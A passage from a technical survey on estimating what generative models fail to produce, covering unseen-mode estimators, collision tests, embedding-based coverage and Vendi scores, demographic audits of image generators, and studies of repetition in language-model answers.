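new modes. For the sample above, $\hat\alpha$ is 0.32. The formula predicts about 16 new modes in the next 1,000 outputs, close to the true averages for both A and B. For the next 100,000 it predicts 213, whereas the true averages are 25 for A and 1,400 for B. The three answers agree about the near future and differ more than fiftyfold about the distant one, though they all fit the same 62, 20 and 8.

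Eriksson also covers draws that arrive in groups, as when an auditor asks a model to list 20 items at once. The items on one list aren't independent, since a model rarely repeats itself within a list. His version treats each list as a single draw and makes no assumption about how its items are related, provided the lists have a maximum length.

### The collision test

With image models, sorting thousands of pictures into modes is often impractical. Arora and Zhang's test, which supplied the evidence of low variety in GANs mentioned earlier, needs only duplicates. It relies on the birthday paradox: among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. If a model chooses equally among $N$ pictures, duplicates become likely once a batch reaches roughly $\sqrt{N}$. The auditor

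1. generates a batch of $M$ pictures;
2. has a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs;
3. looks at those pairs and decides whether any are duplicates;
4. repeats with new batches, and finds the batch size at which about half contain a duplicate.

If a sample of pictures is just large enough that it probably contains duplicates, the square of its size is a rough estimate of the support, the number of distinct pictures the model can produce. Duplicates needn't match pixel for pixel, since a person judges whether two pictures show the same thing. If the program that searches for duplicates misses some, the estimate will be too high, so Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper limits.

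They also give a formula for the case where $N$ pictures hold a share $\rho$ of the total probability. According to their theorem, the chance of a duplicate is at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{M^2\rho}{2N}\right)$$

This is correct when $\rho$ is 1 but too high otherwise. The proof treats all the earlier pictures in the batch as members of the set of $N$, when on average only a share $\rho$ of them are. Both pictures in a matching pair must come from the set, so $\rho$ should be squared. For example, suppose a million equally likely pictures hold a tenth of the probability and the rest never repeat. A batch of 1,000 then contains a duplicate about 0.5% of the time, compared with the theorem's 5%. The mistake hardly affects their main results, which take $\rho$ to be close to 1.

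Those results are from 2017 and concern GANs that are no longer leading models. DCGAN, trained on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, produced duplicates with a probability of at least 50% in batches of about 400 faces, which suggests a support of at most about 160,000. Solving the formula for an even chance gives about 115,000. ALI, which also trains a network to map pictures back to noise, reached that probability at about 1,000 faces, which suggests a support of about a million. A third model, trained on small pictures from CIFAR-10, reached it at 50 pictures for cars and frogs, 100 for cats and trucks, and 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. The closest training pictures looked quite different from the duplicates, so the models weren't simply copying.

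The test fails when the probabilities are very uneven. If one picture holds 10% of the probability and the rest is spread over a practically endless variety, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that picture at least twice, which would lead the auditor to put the support at a few hundred. Something like this happened when Arora and Zhang tested a model trained on photographs of bedrooms. About 5% of its pictures were spoilt by the same noise pattern, and the most similar pairs all consisted of these pictures. Once they ignored those pictures, even the most similar remaining pairs didn't look alike.

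The test measures the chance that two random outputs match, which is $\sum_x p_x^2$. Common modes dominate this sum. In the toy model the sum is 82%, nearly all of it from dogs, and removing the newts wouldn't change it noticeably. So the test can expose a model that keeps repeating itself, but it can barely detect that rare modes are missing.

The test needs only finished pictures, so an auditor can also apply it to diffusion models, using separate batches for each prompt. But it is hard to scale, because if a model were equally likely to produce any of a trillion distinct pictures, the auditor would need a batch of about 1.2 million for an even chance of a duplicate, and the program would have to compare some 700 billion pairs.

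### When the auditor can see the probabilities

An auditor with access to a language model's token probabilities knows the exact probability of every string in the sample. The missing mass of strings is then one minus the total probability of the distinct strings seen, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate it. If 1,000 one-word answers include 62 different words whose probabilities add up to 98.1%, the missing mass is exactly 1.9%, provided the probabilities reflect the temperature and truncation used for sampling.

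Knowing the strings' probabilities also resolves much of the uncertainty that the counts leave. If the modes of Models A and B were single strings, the auditor could tell the models apart by checking the probabilities of the strings seen once. Each would have a probability of 0.08% in A, while about 15 of the 20 in B would have a probability of one in a million. The probabilities can also be used to estimate the total number of strings. A string that had a one-in-1,000 chance of entering the sample stands for about 1,000 strings like it, so the estimate is the sum of the reciprocals of these chances over the strings observed. It would be about 87 for A and 14,700 for B, though B's would have a large chance error, and both would miss strings so rare that none like them appeared in the sample.

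Braams (2026), in *Estimating the missing mass, partition function or evidence*, treats a harder case, common in statistical physics, in which the probabilities are known only up to an unknown constant. The formula for a tuned language model given earlier has this form, since its $Z$ is usually unknown. Write $w(x)$ for the known weight of a string, so that its probability is $w(x)/Z$. A string has a chance of about $1-e^{-n w(x)/Z}$ of appearing in the sample, and dividing each weight by this chance gives an equation for $Z$, which a computer solves by trial:

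$$Z=\sum_{x\,\text{seen}}\frac{w(x)}{1-e^{-n w(x)/Z}}$$

The missing part is $Z$ minus the total weight of the distinct strings seen. This is equivalent to Good–Turing with the observed number of singletons replaced by its expected value given the known weights, which removes some of the noise. If no string occurs twice, the equation has no finite solution.

Long texts almost never occur twice, and even the exact calculation is little help for them. A thousand stories of 200 tokens account for practically none of the total probability, so the missing mass of strings is nearly 100% even if the model writes about only five animals. The auditor wants the missing mass of meanings, which can be no greater than the missing mass of strings. If the strings seen add up to 60%, the other 40% could be all rewordings, all new meanings, or a mixture. To estimate where the missing mass of meanings lies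 between 0 and 40%, the auditor has to return to counting meanings seen once.

### Memorised text

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, used Good–Turing to predict how much more memorised training text further sampling would extract. The method simulates further draws one at a time, picking each outcome according to the Good–Turing probabilities and then updating the counts. The next outcome is therefore a new passage with probability $f_1/n$. This method consistently gave better lower bounds than Chao1 and two other estimators.

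An auditor who already has a passage does not need these estimates, because the model's own probabilities are enough to calculate how many draws it would take to reproduce it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) counts a passage as extractable if $n$ draws would produce it with at least a chosen probability. Because a model might also produce a passage by chance, the paper also tested Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on emails it had not been trained on. With a required probability of 10% and a very large $n$, over 5% of passages from emails in the training data were extractable, compared with less than 1% from the other emails. Good–Turing is still useful for passages that nobody has thought to check.

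### Theorems a model knows but has not mentioned

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed estimator to the knowledge of nine models. They asked models up to 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, and up to 3,000 times for 50 human diseases, at a temperature of 1. They checked every name against reference works, merged different names for the same item, and estimated how many new items would appear in 100 times as many further answers. They concluded that the models typically express only 20% to 50% of what they know.

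The correction changed some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o only 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. ChatGPT-4o's sample had a higher ratio of rare theorems to common ones.

The short-range predictions look sound. Li and colleagues hid part of their data, predicted how many new theorems it contained, and came close for hidden parts up to three times the size of the rest. The totals are much weaker, because they extrapolate to $t = 100$. With 600,000 theorem names, the guarantee by Orlitsky and colleagues runs out at about 16, as calculated above, although real data may be kinder than the worst case. Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates stopped rising at about 80. But their estimator uses only the first $k$ counts, with $k$ at most 10, and as $t$ grows it approaches

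$$k f_1-\binom{k}{2}f_2+\binom{k}{3}f_3-\dots$$

whatever the model. It would level off even if the model had an endless supply of new theorems.

Some of the totals are also inconsistent. Mistral-7B's estimate is 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all diseases. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-1.5-flash have higher estimates for theorems alone than for theorems, lemmas, laws and other mathematical results combined. The totals for the two ChatGPT models differ by about 12%, so errors of this size could easily account for the reversal between them.

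In another test, Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to name a possible use for language models, and 1,000 times to invent a dream job. Most models appeared to have produced about 23% of their possible answers. The researchers read this as a common tendency among models, but it may be partly a result of using the same formula for every model.

### The number of meanings behind ten answers

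At the other extreme, some researchers use ten or fewer answers to estimate what a model has not yet produced. They want to detect invented facts, and they reason that a model that gives many different answers to one question is probably guessing. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) grouped answers by meaning, treating two as the same if each implied the other. If the frequencies of meanings follow Zipf's law, a power law, ten answers will on average miss at least one meaning whenever more than four exist.

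They start from a formula based on Good–Turing. If $k$ meanings appear in $n$ answers, the estimated total is

$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

If ten answers contain four meanings, two of which appear only once, the formula estimates five meanings in total. It equates the share of probability seen with the share of meanings seen, which is right only if seen and unseen meanings are equally common on average. Unseen meanings are usually rarer, so the estimate tends to be low. For the earlier sample with 62 modes, the formula gives 63, well below Chao1's minimum of 87.

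The formula also fails when all ten answers differ, because it then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers in each pair imply each other. They use the second estimate alone when all the answers differ, and the larger of the two otherwise. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) replaces this switch with a gradual blend and reports that most of the gains occur at the smallest sample sizes.

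McCabe and colleagues tested their method on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They used the estimated number of meanings to correct the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. An entropy estimate from ten answers is usually too low. The correction brought it closer to the value from 100 answers for every model and question set. For Mistral-7B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The 100-answer value is probably also too low, because it weights the sampled answers by their probabilities but rescales these to add up to one, which discards the missing mass.

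On its own, the number of meanings was also among the best of the methods compared at identifying wrong answers, ahead of the entropy calculated from the model's own probabilities. But it measures variety, so it can miss errors that a model makes consistently. McCabe and colleagues also assumed the answers were grouped correctly by meaning. A program that treats small changes of wording as new meanings will inflate the count, most of all when there are only ten answers.

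## Comparing samples with a reference collection

An auditor who has only the sample can estimate how much a model hasn't yet produced, but can't identify any of it. With a reference collection, the auditor can look for trusted examples that resemble none of the sampled outputs. Most of this work concerns images, and researchers typically compare thousands of generated pictures with as many photographs.

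### Precision, recall, density and coverage

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compares generated pictures with a reference set. A neural network converts every picture to an embedding, so that pictures with similar content lie close together. Each picture is then surrounded by a ball just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision, which measures realism, is the share of generated pictures that lie inside at least one reference picture's ball. Recall, which measures how much of the reference set the model reaches, is the share of reference pictures that lie inside at least one generated picture's ball. The paper uses 50,000 pictures of each kind and $k=3$.

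Botched outputs can inflate recall. A generated picture that resembles nothing else has a distant nearest neighbour and therefore a huge ball, which may take in reference pictures that the model never comes near. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a score called coverage, which uses the reference pictures' balls instead. With reference pictures $X_1,\dots,X_N$, generated pictures $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$, and $r_k$ for the radius of a picture's ball, the two scores are the shares of reference pictures that meet these conditions:

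$$\text{recall: } |X_i-Y_j|\le r_k(Y_j)\ \text{for some } j \qquad \text{coverage: } |X_i-Y_j|\le r_k(X_i)\ \text{for some } j$$

Density, a replacement for precision, is the average number of reference balls that contain a generated picture, divided by $k$. It weights outputs more heavily where reference pictures are crowded together, and it can exceed 1.

In a small example with $k=1$, five reference pictures lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, and the last two form a separate mode. The model's five outputs lie at 0.2, 0.8, 1.4, 2.2 and 7, and the one at 7 is a botched picture. Every reference ball has a radius of 1. The botched picture's nearest neighbour among the outputs is 4.8 away, so its ball stretches from 2.2 to 11.8.

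| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 of 5 outputs lie in a reference ball | 80% |
| Recall | 5 of 5 reference pictures lie in an output's ball | 100% |
| Density | the outputs lie in 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 reference balls | 140% |
| Coverage | 3 of 5 reference balls contain an output | 60% |

Recall is perfect although the model never produces the mode at 10 and 11. Without the botched picture, recall would be 60%.

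Naeem and colleagues found the same effect in real generators. When they added unusual outputs to the samples, recall rose by more than 11% for celebrity faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

The expected coverage of a perfect model is also known. A reference picture is uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours in the combined sets all come from the reference. With large sets of equal size, each neighbour has an even chance of being a reference picture, so expected coverage is about $1-2^{-k}$, or 97% for the recommended $k=5$. Recall has no such formula, and it was only 67% when Naeem and colleagues drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution.

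They also tested how the scores change as modes become rarer, starting with ten equal modes and gradually moving the outputs into one of them. Coverage fell gradually, but recall hardly changed until that mode held 90% of the outputs, because a few examples of a mode are enough to mark it as reachable. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that both kinds of score estimate one extreme point of a longer precision–recall curve. In theory, that point depends on whether the model can produce a mode at all, not how often it does.

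### Why a single distance cannot identify the missing mode

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was for years the most popular score for image generators. It reduces each set of embeddings to a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the embeddings spread around the mean. With $r$ for reference and $g$ for generated, the distance is

$$\text{FID}=|\mu_r-\mu_g|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

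When the embeddings are single numbers, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose half the reference pictures have an embedding of $-1$ and half have 1. If a model's pictures have embeddings of 0 with probability 3/4, and $-2$ and 2 with probability 1/8 each, their mean and standard deviation match those of the reference pictures. The distance is therefore zero, even though the model misses both reference modes and produces three that the reference collection lacks.

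Even a large distance can result from very different faults. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. One produced good pictures with limited variety, and another produced varied pictures that were nearly all poor, yet their FIDs were almost equal. They also found that BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, had a good FID for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall. Pictures in these classes vary so little that a model can miss much of the variation and still have a low FID.

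### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure the variety of a set without any reference. The auditor chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical pictures and 0 for completely different ones, and puts the similarity of every pair into a matrix $K$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

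$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. If pictures of the same mode are identical and pictures of different modes have similarity 0, each nonzero eigenvalue is one mode's share of the sample, and ten equally common modes score 10. Two pictures score 2 if their similarity is 0, about 1.75 if it is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical.

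The score is therefore an effective number of different things in the sample. It doesn't measure whether they are the right things. If a model replaces pictures of male nurses with an equal number of meaningless pictures, the score may stay the same or rise, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure of quality. More varied prompts can also raise the score. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) corrects for this by subtracting the entropy of the prompts from the joint entropy of prompts and pictures.

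### A mode with one picture in a thousand

Suppose 10 of 10,000 reference pictures belong to one mode, and a model never produces that mode but otherwise matches the reference. Those 10 pictures are 0.1% of the reference, so missing them lowers recall by at most 0.001. Coverage is no better at detecting the loss. At $k=5$, even a perfect model would leave about 312 reference pictures uncovered, and that number would vary by about 18 between samples if the pictures were independent. The missing mode raises it to about 322, which is within that variation.

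Adding a mode of 0.1% to ten equal, fully distinct ones raises the Vendi score only from 10.00 to about 10.06. The auditor can increase this difference by changing the order of the entropy. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, define a score for every order $q$ from zero upwards:

$$\text{Vendi}_q=\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit at $q=1$. Raising a small share to a power below 1 makes it count for more, and a power above 1 makes it count for less.

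| Order $q$ | Ten equal modes | After adding a mode of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.70 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.19 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.06 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.02 |
| Infinite | 10 | 10.01 |

The sum at order 2 is the quantity behind the collision test, which is nearly blind to rare modes for the same reason.

Order 0 is less suitable than the table suggests, because it counts every nonzero eigenvalue, including those produced by small differences between pictures of the same mode. Pasarkar and Dieng tested this trade-off on simulated shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. They compared the scores from 20,000 molecules before and after removing a state that made up about 1% of the samples. The scores changed considerably at orders 0.5 and 1, but hardly at all at very low and very high orders. They conclude that very low orders can detect a rare mode only if the common modes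 have little internal variety, which is seldom true of photographs.

They also recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates, but they seem to interpret the score backwards. They take a high score as a sign of many near-copies, but in their formula the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue. A large group of near-copies increases that eigenvalue and lowers the score.

*GAIT* (Gallego, Vani and colleagues, 2020) uses a related entropy based on each item's distinctiveness, which is one divided by its average similarity to a random draw. Sorting the outputs by distinctiveness would give an auditor a list of the strangest ones, but only from among those the model has produced.

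The coverage result for each reference picture is more useful here than the average. An auditor can sort the 322 uncovered reference pictures by content. If they include all ten pictures of one mode, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model that matched the reference would almost certainly have produced at least one similar picture. Calculating coverage separately for each mode also reveals partial losses. If a mode has 100 of the 10,000 reference pictures but only 10 of the 10,000 outputs, the formula of Naeem and colleagues implies that coverage within the mode falls from about 97% to 39%, while overall coverage falls by only about 0.6 percentage points.

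### Counting classes, bins and objects

If the auditor already has names for the modes, the simplest approach is to classify every output and count how many fall in each mode. A mode that makes up 0.1% of the reference should appear about ten times in 10,000 outputs, and a model that matched the reference would produce none in only about one in 20,000 samples of that size. A count of zero is strong evidence of a shortfall, even though losing the mode barely changes recall. The classifier has to be accurate, because a few false positives could hide the absence. Class counts also miss losses within a class. Friedman and Dieng found that GANs could produce every class in a labelled dataset and still be less varied than the dataset.

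Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, dispense with labels. They group the training pictures into bins of similar pictures, assign each generated picture to the nearest bin, and test whether its share of the generated pictures differs from its share of the training pictures. For a bin with shares $p_r$ and $p_g$ in two sets of $n$ pictures, and an average share of $\bar p$, the test statistic is

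$$z=\frac{p_r-p_g}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

A value above about 2 or below about -2 counts as a significant difference. The score is the number of bins that differ significantly, and the auditor can look at the pictures in each one. Richardson and Weiss compared GANs with a mixture of normal distributions, a much simpler statistical model. The mixture's pictures were less sharp, but it captured the full distribution better.

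Whether this comparison reveals a rare mode depends on how the pictures are binned. With 10,000 pictures in each set, a bin that holds only the ten pictures of the missing mode gives $z=3.2$. If the mode shares a bin with 90 other pictures, the counts are 100 and 90, and $z$ is 0.7, too small to distinguish from chance. Using more bins makes the mode more likely to get its own, but it also produces more false alarms. With 100 bins and the usual 5% threshold, about five will be flagged by chance. An auditor who corrects for this needs a $z$ of about 3.5, so even the bin holding only the missing mode would not be flagged.

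In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for kinds of objects that a generator leaves out of its pictures. They used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, to compare how much of the picture each kind takes up in real and generated scenes. A GAN trained on photographs of churches left out people, cars and fences. When they searched for the closest match the generator could make to particular photographs, the people and fences were typically missing rather than badly drawn.

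This method can only find objects that the segmentation network was trained to label. It may also report an object as missing when the model draws it too poorly for the network to recognise.

### Counting people in generated pictures

Demographic audits count the people in generated images by group and usually compare the counts with official statistics. In *Demographic Representation in 3 Leading Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generators*, Ali, Tang and colleagues (2023) requested photographs of surgeons' faces in eight specialties, totalling 800 pictures per model. Reviewers classified the people shown by gender and race, and the researchers compared each group's share with its share among practising surgeons and surgical trainees in the United States.

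| | Women | Non-white people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0.5% |
| Practising surgeons | 14.7% | 22.8% |
| Surgical trainees | 35.8% | 37.4% |

Midjourney produced no women in 800 pictures of surgeons. If the pictures had matched the proportion of women among practising surgeons, about 118 would have shown women. By the rule of three, the rate at which Midjourney produced women for these prompts was probably below 0.4%. Specifying Nigeria or China in the prompt increased the share of non-white surgeons but not that of women.

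The result of a comparison depends as much on the choice of reference as on the counts. DALL-E 2's pictures closely match practising surgeons, but the share of women in them is less than half that among trainees. Its better figures may also reflect the service more than the model, because OpenAI had announced in 2022 that DALL-E 2 would diversify the people in its pictures when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. The audit took place in May 2023, and the companies have since replaced all three models, so its percentages can't be used to judge current ones.

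Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) cover many more situations in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs without mentioning gender, and generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five models. Automatic filtering removed pictures that showed nobody or people of different genders, leaving 2,293,295. Women appeared mostly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. The large number of prompts helps show where a model's stereotypes lie, but the study is less suited to measuring very rare cases. If all 200 pictures for one prompt show women, the upper limit on the share of men is still 1.5%. The filtering also affects the results, since it removed nearly 30% of the pictures, including any showing a man and a woman together.

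### Clustering the differences between two sets

Class counts require a list of modes, and ordinary bins may merge a rare mode with a common one. Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024), in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models*, present a method called KEN that searches directly for groups of pictures that are much more common in one set than in the other. It builds a similarity-based matrix for each set, multiplies the second by a chosen factor $\eta$, and subtracts it from the first. If the modes are fully distinct, with shares $p_i$ in the first set and $q_i$ in the second, the eigenvalues of the result are

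$$p_i-\eta\,q_i$$

Only modes more than $\eta$ times as common in the first set give positive eigenvalues. The pictures that contribute most to each positive eigenvalue show what the pictures in that mode have in common. To find what a model lacks, the auditor uses the reference collection as the first set and the model's outputs as the second.

In the earlier nurse example, men appear in one in ten reference pictures but only one in 10,000 of the model's pictures. With $\eta=10$, the value for men is $0.1-0.001=0.099$, and the value for women is about $-9.1$. The method therefore picks out the men even if nobody thought to look for them, provided that the similarity function separates male nurses from female ones.

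The amount of computation KEN needs grows quickly with the number of pictures. *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jalali and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version called FINC, which approximates the similarities with a fixed number of random features, so the matrix doesn't grow with the sample. The researchers applied FINC to large image collections and widely used generators, and found kinds of pictures that the generators produced at different rates.

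Very rare modes are still hard to find, because a missing mode of 0.1% has an eigenvalue of 0.001, which can easily be hard to distinguish from sampling noise and ordinary variation within the common modes. KEN and FINC are best at finding fairly common kinds of picture that a model has almost stopped producing. Once they have found a candidate group, the auditor can define it as a mode and count it in a new sample.

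### Failed checks and proposed repairs

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current scores of fidelity (realism) and diversity are flawed. They tested six pairs of scores on artificial data where the right behaviour is known. The diversity scores included recall, coverage and the probabilistic recall that Park and Kim (2023) had proposed in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*. On 14 checks of whether a score measures what it should, probabilistic recall passed seven, and no other diversity score passed more than five. The checks that concern modes gave these results:

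| Change in the generated data | Recall | Coverage | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten modes disappear one by one | pass | pass | pass |
| Nine of ten modes shrink together | fail | pass | pass |
| Missing modes appear, followed by invented ones | pass | fail | pass |
| One broad mode replaces two separate ones | fail | fail | fail |

They recommend against using any of these scores to judge a model in absolute terms, although the scores may still help compare models. Passing a check is also weak evidence in an audit of rare modes, because a score that reacts to the loss of nine modes out of ten may not react to the loss of 0.1%.

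One objection is that artificial data are too simple to represent real pictures. Räisä and colleagues answer that a score that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This argument is reasonable for the checks on missing modes, but less so for some of the others. For example, a score that can't tell rounded numbers from unrounded ones might be useless for tables of data and still work well for photographs. Räisä and colleagues accept that not every check matters in every setting, and that an imperfect score can be useful to someone who knows its faults.

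Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, accept the criticism and propose replacements. Clipped Coverage counts the outputs in each reference picture's ball, divides by $k$, and caps the result at 1:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\left(\frac{\text{outputs in the ball of }X_i}{k},\,1\right)$$

The average is then rescaled so that a score of 0.8 means the outputs cover the reference as well as a mixture of 80% real and 20% useless pictures would. Clipped Density similarly caps the credit for each output, so that good outputs in crowded regions can't make up for bad ones. In the example with five pictures, this lowers density from 140% to 80%.

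In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage score that fell in proportion to the share of bad outputs. The paper also reports good results on the artificial checks. The new scores are easier to interpret, but they are still averages, so if a model lost a mode that made up 0.1% of the data and made slightly more of everything else, Clipped Coverage would fall by only about 0.001.

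*CADMA* (2026) continues the criticism, arguing that most recall-type scores treat coverage as purely geometric and can rate a model highly even when it covers the real distribution poorly.

### Choices that change the score

All embedding-based scores depend on what the embedding network can distinguish. Naeem and colleagues measured a GAN's handwritten digits with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and obtained a density of 0.047. A small network with random weights gave a density of 0.491 for the same kind of samples. For generated recordings of spoken digits, converted to pictures of their sound frequencies, switching networks in the same way raised coverage from 0.020 to 0.653. The scores rose because the ImageNet network was poorly suited to the samples, not because the samples had improved.

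An embedding can also hide a missing mode. In one check by Räisä and colleagues, the two sets differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and none of the scores responded properly. If an embedding mostly records uniforms, hospital beds and lighting, pictures of female nurses could cover the reference pictures of male nurses. An auditor can test for this by removing the male nurses from a set of real photographs and checking whether the score falls.

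Raising the number of neighbours, $k$, makes the balls larger and easier to hit. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that this increases both precision and recall. Rare modes pose a further problem because, at $k=5$, a reference picture needs five others of its own mode to keep its ball from reaching into a different one. If the reference has only three pictures of a mode, their balls extend to pictures of another mode, and outputs of that other mode may cover the three pictures.

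Räisä and colleagues found that all the scores also changed with the size of the dataset, and many still changed at around 10,000 pictures. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable with very large samples. An auditor comparing two models should therefore use the same embedding, $k$ and number of pictures for both.

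If the reference lacks some kind of output, comparing samples with it won't reveal that the model lacks it too. The comparison can even penalize a better model. For example, if the reference has no male nurses, a model that draws them may lose precision because those pictures resemble nothing in the reference. Shared gaps are a particular risk when the reference comes from the training data. A small reference can also miss a rare mode by chance.

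Comparing the reference with outside information, such as employment statistics, a list of species or a second collection from a different source, can reveal some of these gaps. An auditor who knows of a rare mode can also add several dozen examples of it and report its coverage separately. Because the added examples overrepresent the mode, the auditor can use them to check whether the model produces it, but needs another source for the correct rate.

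## Measuring the variety of a language model's answers

Some prompts, such as requests for a joke or a name for a horse, have no complete list of good answers to compare against. To measure variety on such a prompt, an auditor samples many answers to it, groups them by meaning, and looks at how widely they spread over the groups. The simplest score is the number of distinct groups. Another is the effective number of groups, calculated from the entropy of each group's share of the answers. It equals the Vendi score when answers in the same group count as identical and answers in different groups count as completely different.

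If eight of ten metaphors compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, there are three groups, but the effective number of groups is only about 1.9 because most of the metaphors are in one group.

Both scores mostly reflect the common answers. Ten stories from the toy model feature 1.71 different animals on average, and otters and newts together contribute only 0.01 of that, so the score would barely change if the model stopped writing about them.

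### Ten answers to each prompt

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as a request for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa, and took the other 1,000 from WildChat. Each model answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names didn't count as different.

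A small language model, trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, sorted the answers into groups. It compared each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group, and put the answer in the first group that matched or started a new group if none did. On 100 further pairs, this classifier agreed with people 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 71% according to its appendix.

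Errors of this size could change the scores substantially. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs at random, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 2.0 out of 10 instead of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 1.76, so the classifier probably makes this mistake less often when answers are nearly identical. But a gap of a few tenths between two models could easily come from errors in the grouping.

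Most of the gaps were larger than that. GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers out of ten on average, and Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model tested, gave 6.74. Among the Gemma 2 models, the score fell from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. Small models also write more bad answers, which can count as new ones. On a second score, which gives credit only for new answers and weights them by quality, Llama-3.2-1B scored lower than GPT-4o.

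Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts themselves. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize for mathematicians, they named seven different people, while four of five published answers from GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani. The eight people gave more varied answers than most of the models. They all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group's answers would probably have varied even more. However, this compares eight people with one model, and a single person asked eight times for the best car would probably repeat the same one. *NoveltyBench* leaves open whether a model's answers should vary as much as one person's or as much as a group's.

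### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

How much a model repeats itself doesn't determine how much it resembles other models. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each repeats itself every time, but their answers never match. If both models use each comparison with equal probability, two answers match half the time whether they come from the same model or different ones, so switching models adds no variety.

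In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of sameness. They chose 100 open-ended prompts from 26,000 they had extracted from WildChat. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of more than 70 models, and they describe 25 of those models in detail. They computed an embedding for each answer and averaged the similarity over pairs, rather than sorting the answers into groups.

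The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and was highest between DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. For each prompt, the researchers also pooled the 25 models' answers and took the 50 most similar, which came from about eight different models on average. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word, though models from one developer may share much of their training.

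Answers to unrelated prompts had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Using them as a baseline exaggerates the repetition, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas in the original answers had similarities above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, so the repetition still looks real.

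The critique also collected 9,000 metaphors on 12 topics from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. A language model then labelled what each of the 750 metaphors about time compared time to.

| | Share of the 750 answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
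| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

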